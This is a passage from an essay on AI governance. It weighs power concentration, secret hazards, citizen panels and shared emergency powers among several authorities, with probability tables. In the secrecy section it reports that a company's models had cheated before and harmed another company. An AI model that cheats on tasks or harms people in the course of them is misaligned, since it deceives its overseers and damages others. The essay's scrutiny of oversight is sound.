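The growth argument may be wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slight lead in AI models would turn into military domination, given that manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. The steady doubling that METR reports is also just ordinary exponential growth, though growth could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it said that the large model, Sol, had carried out the later training of the small one, Luna, after fairly brief instructions. Tang was not very alarmed, because Luna was the weaker model, but a model that trains a stronger successor would be more worrying.

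If a leader tried to seize power, deliberation could help officials, soldiers and engineers refuse together, but it could not show whether an AI system secretly obeyed one person. Finding this out would require inspectors with access to the system, and a court or legislature whose orders people still followed.

Measures against other risks can make this one worse. In June 2026, the US government feared that attackers could use Anthropic's Fable 5 against critical infrastructure, and imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic shut the service down. Anthropic has since released a newer version to the public. But Tang warned on archive.tw that the strongest systems may stay with a few governments and technology giants while everyone else gets weaker ones. That would reduce the number of people who could attack a power grid, but it would also leave fewer people able to resist whoever had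 the best AI.

### What if the danger is secret?

A public debate about a new way to make a deadly virus could teach people how to make it. Polis is particularly unsuitable for this because it shows each participant's statements to the others.

The public can often debate a safety rule without learning the dangerous details behind it. People can decide whether DNA suppliers must screen their orders, who pays and how large the fines are, while a small group of biologists keeps the list of dangerous sequences. This works less well when the decision depends on the secret information. Nobody can judge whether a ban on some line of research is too broad without knowing roughly what the research makes possible.

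A small panel of citizens chosen at random could see the evidence under an oath of secrecy. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking it, a panel of 12 would have an 11% chance of a leak, and an assembly of 100 a 63% chance. Twelve people cannot represent a country well, so the panel would be better suited to checking the experts' reasoning than to making the decision. It could also publish its verdict and the number of members who disagreed.

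Secrecy can also protect the people who caused the danger. According to Tang's September article, OpenAI admitted in its report on the Hugging Face incident that its models had cheated before. Outsiders found out only after the models had harmed another company. Tang wants every check on AI to be completely open. That is right for failures like these, but not for instructions for making a virus. An independent body should decide which secrets are legitimate, because a company has a reason to hide its own mistakes by classifying them as dangerous knowledge.

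### Several authorities instead of one

If these risks require binding power, several authorities could share it instead of a single controller. Each could have limited legal powers, answer to courts and voters, and use public deliberation to set its priorities. Taiwan's scam law worked roughly like this, with parliament writing the rules and a ministry fining Meta under them.

To see why the number of authorities matters, suppose that any one authority has a 2% chance each year of trying to abuse an emergency power, and a 10% chance of failing to use it when it should.

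| Who has to agree | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a necessary action fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One controller | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three authorities | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| All three authorities | 0.0008% | 27% |
| Two of three authorities | 0.12% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of the three authorities to agree is better than a single controller on both counts. But this depends on their making mistakes independently. If one president appoints all three heads, or all three authorities rely on the same AI model for advice, they may behave like a single controller.

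Tang's July column on SayIt makes a similar case by comparing the oversight of AI systems to an exam with more than one invigilator. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Tang also calls for "plural governance" built around organisations that are neither states nor companies. Such groups can expose a dangerous system, but they cannot switch it off unless the law gives them the power to do so.

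Supporters of a central controller can reply that this is still too weak for the worst cases. If anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, even a 2.8% failure rate would be far too high. Several authorities have a better chance of controlling a danger that depends on something they can monitor, such as DNA suppliers or large stocks of chips.

The harder problem is that national authorities have no power beyond their borders. The United States and China could still bind their own developers under a treaty, inspect each other and threaten to resume the race if the other cheated. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Barrett's work on treaties offers some support, since such threats are more credible between two countries than among two hundred. But Chinese citizens would have little say in what their government agreed to, and people in the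 other countries would have none.
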